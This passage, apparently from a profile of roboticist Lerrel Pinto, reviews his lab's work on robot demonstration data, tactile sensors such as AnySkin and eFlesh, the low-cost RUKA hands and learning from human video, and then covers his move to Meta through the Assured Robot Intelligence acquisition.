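In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) returned to demonstrations, but collected them in enough places that the robot would not need new ones in an unfamiliar place. They trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, standing a fallen bottle upright, pulling a tissue from its box and picking up a paper bag. For most tasks, they used an improved Stick to record about 1,000 demonstrations across about 40 environments. They had only 525 demonstrations for opening drawers.

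They tested each policy in five new environments, using kitchens the robot had not been in, newly bought furniture and new objects. Without retraining, the policies succeeded in 74.4% of attempts. The team then used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check frames from the robot's camera after each attempt and determine whether the task was done. If not, the robot returned to its starting pose and tried again, up to ten times. This raised the success rate to 90%, and successful runs took 1.31 tries on average.

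The checker also caused about half of the remaining failures. In 4.8% of runs it marked a failed attempt as a success, and the robot stopped. Retrying also helps only when a failure leaves things roughly as they were, which is true of a missed drawer handle but not of a dropped glass.

The most useful experiment on where data should come from compared two datasets of equal size. One had about 25 demonstrations from each of many environments, and the other had about 200 from each of five or six. Both produced good policies for opening doors, but for standing objects upright, where the objects and surroundings vary more, performance fell by 50% with the less varied data. This supports the conclusion of the 2018 homes study.

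Data quality also mattered. With about 500 demonstrations each, policies trained on data from experienced people did better than those trained on data from inexperienced people, and combining the two sometimes gave worse results than using the experienced people's data alone. The choice of learning algorithm made little difference by comparison. The two best algorithms performed about equally, and simpler ones were not far behind.

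These policies were narrow. The two-fingered gripper could not turn round doorknobs, and someone had to place the robot in front of the task. The successor by Cui and colleagues covers the broader skills of picking up objects in general, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. It used 20,365 demonstrations from 424 environments, about 23 hours of data. Picking up arbitrary objects took 14,606 of the demonstrations, whereas about a thousand had been enough for tissues or paper bags.

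The main change was to give the policy a point in space that the gripper should touch. In each demonstration of picking or opening, a program finds the moment when the fingers stop closing because they have met the object, then calculates the contact point's position in the earlier images. When the robot is in use, a person taps the object on a screen or a vision model points to it. The policy succeeded at closing doors and drawers 96% of the time with this point and 58% without it. With checking and retrying, success rates in new places were 90% for picking, 91% for opening and 98% for closing.

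Cui and colleagues also compared their policy with a version of π0.5 that Physical Intelligence had adapted to a public robot dataset. Given the same object descriptions, their policy picked up 81% of the objects and π0.5 picked up 25%. This is good evidence that a modest amount of well-chosen data can be enough for a single skill, but it does not show that the smaller policy is better overall. Picking was one of the three skills it was built for, the two systems used different grippers and cameras, and π0.5 can do many other tasks.

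For longer jobs, Cui and colleagues had a larger model choose which skill to use next. The robot cleared a table in all ten attempts, but fetched a bag of coffee from a cabinet in only six. In most of the failures, the robot opened the cabinet door partway, the checker classified the door as open, and the robot then hit it while reaching for the bag.

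## Touch, human data and the move to industry, 2024 to 2026

In February 2026, Pinto gave a talk at Rutgers called "Robot Data is Not Enough Data". According to the Rutgers Bloustein School, he argued that teleoperated data had driven the past decade of robot learning and that this strategy was "hitting a wall". Such data is costly and slow to collect and covers few situations. He also complained that nobody knows which demonstrations or labels matter most, so a laboratory may pay for more data of the wrong kind. He wanted robots to learn directly from people, to use touch as well as cameras, and to plan ahead instead of only reacting.

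By then his lab had worked on touch, learning from people and planning. The evidence is fairly good for the first two, although most of it comes from short tasks. It is weaker for planning, which the lab had tried with DINO-WM and in the longer tasks that Cui and colleagues gave their robot, where the results were mixed.

### Touch

When a robot pushes a plug towards a socket, its gripper often hides the point of contact from the cameras. *Tactile sensing*, which measures contact and force at the robot's fingers or skin, can help, but most robot-learning studies leave it out. In *AnySkin*, Bhirangi, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the sensors' cost, inconvenience and inconsistency. Soft sensors wear out, and a replacement gives slightly different readings, so a policy trained with the old sensor may fail with the new one.

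AnySkin is a silicone skin, 2 mm thick, that fits over a robot's fingertip. It contains tiny magnetised particles, and five sensors underneath measure their magnetic field. When an object presses or drags on the skin, the particles move and the field changes. The older ReSkin sensor worked the same way, but its makers magnetised the silicone while it was still liquid, which spread the particles unevenly. Bhirangi and colleagues magnetised the skin after it had set, used much finer particles, and shaped the skin so that it lines up with the sensors by itself. Together these changes cut the variation between copies by more than three-quarters. People new to the sensor took an average of 12 seconds to replace a skin.

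To find out whether touch helps, the team teleoperated a robot arm through 96 demonstrations of each of three tasks. They trained one policy on camera images alone and another on images and touch, then tested the second policy again with a new skin. The table gives successes out of ten attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch | Cameras and touch, new skin |
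|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Swiping a card | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Inserting a USB cable | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Touch more than tripled the success rate on every task. The USB policy lost almost half its successes when the skin was changed, and results varied considerably between training runs, but the policies still did better than those with cameras alone. With ReSkin, successes at inserting the plug fell from 6.0 to 1.7 after a change of skin, no better than a policy without touch.

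The experiment shows that a demonstration is much more useful if the robot also records touch data. All of these demonstrations were teleoperated, however, so the experiment is not evidence that robots can do without teleoperation.

Making AnySkin requires a vacuum chamber and a machine that produces strong magnetic pulses. *eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the silicone with a springy 3D-printed lattice that holds ordinary magnets costing less than $5. Neighbouring magnets point in alternating directions, which reduces the interference from nearby magnetic objects that also affects AnySkin. The team's software turns a computer model of a rounded or box-like part into a printable sensor, and they made versions for fingertips, an arm sleeve and the foot of a four-legged robot. The sensor located contacts to within about half a millimetre. On four precise tasks, including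 the three above, policies using cameras and eFlesh averaged 91% success, which the team reports as a 40% improvement over cameras alone.

### RUKA, 2025

Robot hands with several fingers can do things that a two-fingered gripper cannot, but they are expensive. The Allegro hand, which many laboratories use, costs about $16,000, and the Shadow Hand costs more than $100,000. In April 2025, Pinto's lab released RUKA, a hand that other laboratories can 3D-print and build from published designs for under $1,300.

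RUKA's motors pull on cords that work like tendons, which keeps the hand as small as a person's. But the cords rub and go slack, so the same turn of a motor does not always bend a finger by the same amount. Engineers can deal with this by fitting each joint with an encoder, a sensor that measures its angle. In his launch post, Pinto called control without joint encoders the key technical breakthrough and credited it to self-supervised data collection and learning. The idea resembles his 2015 grasping work, except that here the robot learns about its own fingers.

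The RUKA hand was cheap, but its control method relied on expensive motion-capture gloves. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), with Pinto as a co-author, acknowledge in *Ruka-v2* that this made the method hard for other laboratories to reproduce. The second version uses a simpler model of how the motors move the joints. It also comes with magnetic joint sensors that researchers can attach to calibrate the hand. The lab had deliberately left joint sensors out of the first version less than a year earlier.

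Ruka-v2 costs under $1,500 in materials, adds a wrist and lets the fingers spread sideways. People who teleoperated both versions through three tasks took 51.3% less time with the new one and succeeded 21.2% more often. Better hands can therefore make teleoperated data faster to collect, which weakens one of the objections to it raised in the talk.

### Learning from human video

A person can record a demonstration without a robot by folding a towel in front of a camera, but a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. In *Point Policy*, Haldar and Pinto (2025) dealt with this difference by training the policy on a few points in space instead of images.

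Two cameras film a person doing the task. Software finds the thumb and index finger in both views and calculates their 3D positions. The midpoint between the fingertips gives the gripper's position, and the program treats the gripper as closed when the fingertips are less than 7 cm apart. For the objects, a person marks some useful points on a single frame for each task, and vision models find and follow the same points in all the other videos. The policy learns to predict where the gripper's points should go next from the recent positions of all the points. Since the points look the same whether they came from a hand or a gripper, the policy can control a robot without any training data from that robot.

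Haldar and Pinto recorded 190 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as closing an oven and putting a bottle on a rack. The robot succeeded 88% of the time with objects from the videos and 74% of the time with new ones. The best competing method succeeded 13% of the time with the familiar objects. Much of that gap probably came from more accurate depth measurements. One competing method also used points but took their depth from the camera's built-in sensor, and it failed every time. With depth calculated from two views, its success rate on three of the tasks rose to 72%.

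Haldar and Pinto also compared human demonstrations with teleoperated ones on four tasks. They used the same number of each, 20 or 30 per task, and then trained on both sets together.

| Task | Human video | Teleoperated robot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread on a plate | 19/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Fold a towel | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Sweep with a broom | 9/10 | 4/10 | 8/10 |
| Stand a bottle upright | 16/20 | 12/20 | 8/20 |

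This is the lab's most direct evidence for the talk's argument. Human video did at least as well as teleoperation on every task. It did clearly better at sweeping, a motion that was hard to perform through a virtual-reality headset, which made the teleoperated demonstrations noisy. Adding the robot data doubled the number of demonstrations but halved the success rate with the bottle. Haldar and Pinto suggest this is because people and robots may do the same task in different ways. The comparison was small and tested only one teleoperation system, so a better one might have closed much of the gap.

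These videos were also quite unlike internet videos, because the cameras were fixed and calibrated to the robot's workspace. *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a study by NYU and Meta, moved most of the recording out of that workspace. A person wearing Meta's Aria Gen 2 smart glasses records 50 demonstrations of a task on any surface in about ten minutes, then one more in the robot's workspace. The glasses track the wearer's head and hands, and software calculates the depth of the scene. The resulting policy controls a five-fingered robot hand.

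The robot succeeded 86% of the time at both pressing a toaster's lever and picking up a toy. Policies trained only on the 50 outside demonstrations never succeeded at either task, while those trained only on the workspace demonstration succeeded 30% of the time with the toaster and 10% with the toy. The outside recordings provided variety, and the workspace recording aligned them with the robot's coordinates. The policies worked with some new objects of similar shape but performed poorly when the shape and weight changed a lot, as when a packet of popcorn replaced the toy.

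Video also does not record how hard a person squeezes. Guzey and colleagues worked around this with a fixed rule that closes the thumb and another finger further when the policy brings them within 5 cm of each other. That may be enough to hold a toy, but a fragile object would need more care. Pinto's calls for human data and for touch are therefore somewhat in conflict. Human video is cheap to collect partly because it needs little equipment, while the AnySkin policies learned from touch because a robot wearing the sensor had performed every demonstration.

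Guzey and colleagues suggest giving people gloves that estimate force, or sensors that measure muscle activity. Bhirangi and colleagues suggest adding AnySkin to hand-held tools like the Stick, the reacher-grabber from the home studies. The AnySkin idea seems more practical because the person would use the same kind of gripper as the robot.

The lab's human datasets are still small. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) points out that *Point Policy* and its follow-up worked only with grippers and did not use internet-scale video, which left the problem of getting much more data unsolved.

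### The case for more robot data

Some researchers expect large-scale imitation to succeed. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, starting with large-scale training by imitation and then moving to reinforcement learning in simulation. He cites the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computing power and data tend to overtake more specialised ones. He says early language models kept improving because almost every new web page contained something new.

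That forecast rests on analogy rather than measurement. One weakness in the analogy is that a new web page usually adds some information, while another hundred demonstrations in the same room may add very little, as the lab had found in its work on robots in homes.

The π0.5 study from Physical Intelligence is stronger evidence than *Point Policy* or *Dexterity from Smart Lenses*. Its robots did long cleaning jobs in unfamiliar homes, while the policies in the other two papers each do one short task in a prepared workspace. Pinto therefore seems to overstate the case when he calls collecting more of the same data a "dead end". But π0.5 also depended on images and text from the web, which fits the milder claim in his title that robot data is not enough.

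The two sides overlap, because learning from human video is also a form of imitation. They disagree mainly about whether the next thousand hours of training data should come from people operating robots or from people wearing cameras while they work. Haldar and Pinto's comparison favours human video, but it used 30 demonstrations per task, so it can't establish what would happen with a thousand hours.

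### Fauna Robotics and Assured Robot Intelligence

Reports differ on who founded Fauna Robotics. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) reports that Pinto was a co-founder and left in 2025. Transport Topics' *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids* names only Rob Cochran and Josh Merel as co-founders, both of whom moved to Amazon. The most likely explanation is that Pinto had left before Amazon bought the company, and reporters listed only the founders who were still there. His role and departure date come from press reports, and neither Fauna nor Pinto is known to have confirmed them.

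If the 2025 date is right, he left before Fauna introduced its first robot, Sprout, in January 2026. Sprout is about 3.5 feet tall and costs $50,000. It can pick up a teddy bear but can't lift anything heavy, according to Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). The company sold it mainly to research laboratories, and Fauna Robotics (2026) listed NYU and the University of California San Diego, where Xiaolong Wang taught, among its early customers.

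Pinto and Wang started Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) around spring 2025. The company was building general-purpose models for humanoid robots that would do physical work such as household chores. It had raised an undisclosed sum from the investment firm AIX Ventures. ARI published little about its technology, and SiliconANGLE found that its single-page website did not describe the software.

Wang explained the sale to Meta in a post on X, quoted in THE Journal's *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (2026). He wrote that work with customers had convinced the founders that they needed a general-purpose robot, that it would be a humanoid, and that progress would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". Pinto had argued something similar at Rutgers three months earlier, although Wang's "alone" allows a larger role for teleoperation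 than Pinto's "dead end".

Wang also wrote that Meta had the key components for this plan. The quoted passage does not list them, but smart glasses may be one. SiliconANGLE speculated that people might use Meta's glasses to control robots remotely, and the study by Guzey and colleagues suggests the glasses could also record people's everyday movements as training data.

At Meta, the team works with Meta Robotics Studio, a group set up in 2025 to develop technology for humanoids. Quartz reports that Meta expects the team to contribute to model design, robot control and "self-learning", which SiliconANGLE describes as learning by trial and error. Pinto's new job may therefore include work on a version of his oldest idea, robots that generate their own training data.

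Pinto's current status at NYU is unclear, including whether he resigned or took leave. He gave NYU as his affiliation on the *Ruka-v2* paper in March 2026. In May, the TechCrunch report *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions* said he had "previously taught at NYU". Doolpa's *Meta Acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to Build the 'Android of Humanoid Robots'* (2026) quotes his personal website as saying he leads work on robotics models at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

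According to The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, Meta has since built a prototype humanoid with the Chinese company Fourier as part of an effort to develop robots for homes. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores* that the second version is codenamed Max 2. Any role Pinto has in the project is not public.

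### Public views

Pinto has been consistent about what he wants robots to do. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that home robots should become "a more integral part of our lives", and in 2025 he discussed robots that adapt to new homes on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 121*. He has changed his emphasis more on where the data should come from. The 2023 profile said his answer to the data shortage was to have robots collect their own. By 2026 he was arguing that they should learn from people.

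He has also favoured open and affordable hardware, and his lab published the designs for AnySkin, eFlesh and both RUKA hands. It isn't clear how much of this will continue at Meta. Any laboratory can print the files his lab published, but Meta plans to license its humanoid technology to other manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*.

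Haldar and Pinto wrote that they used recorded video partly because learning by trial and error in the real world can be unsafe. This concern is more about how robots are trained than about how a finished robot should behave around people. No public statement by Pinto on the wider risks of AI was found.
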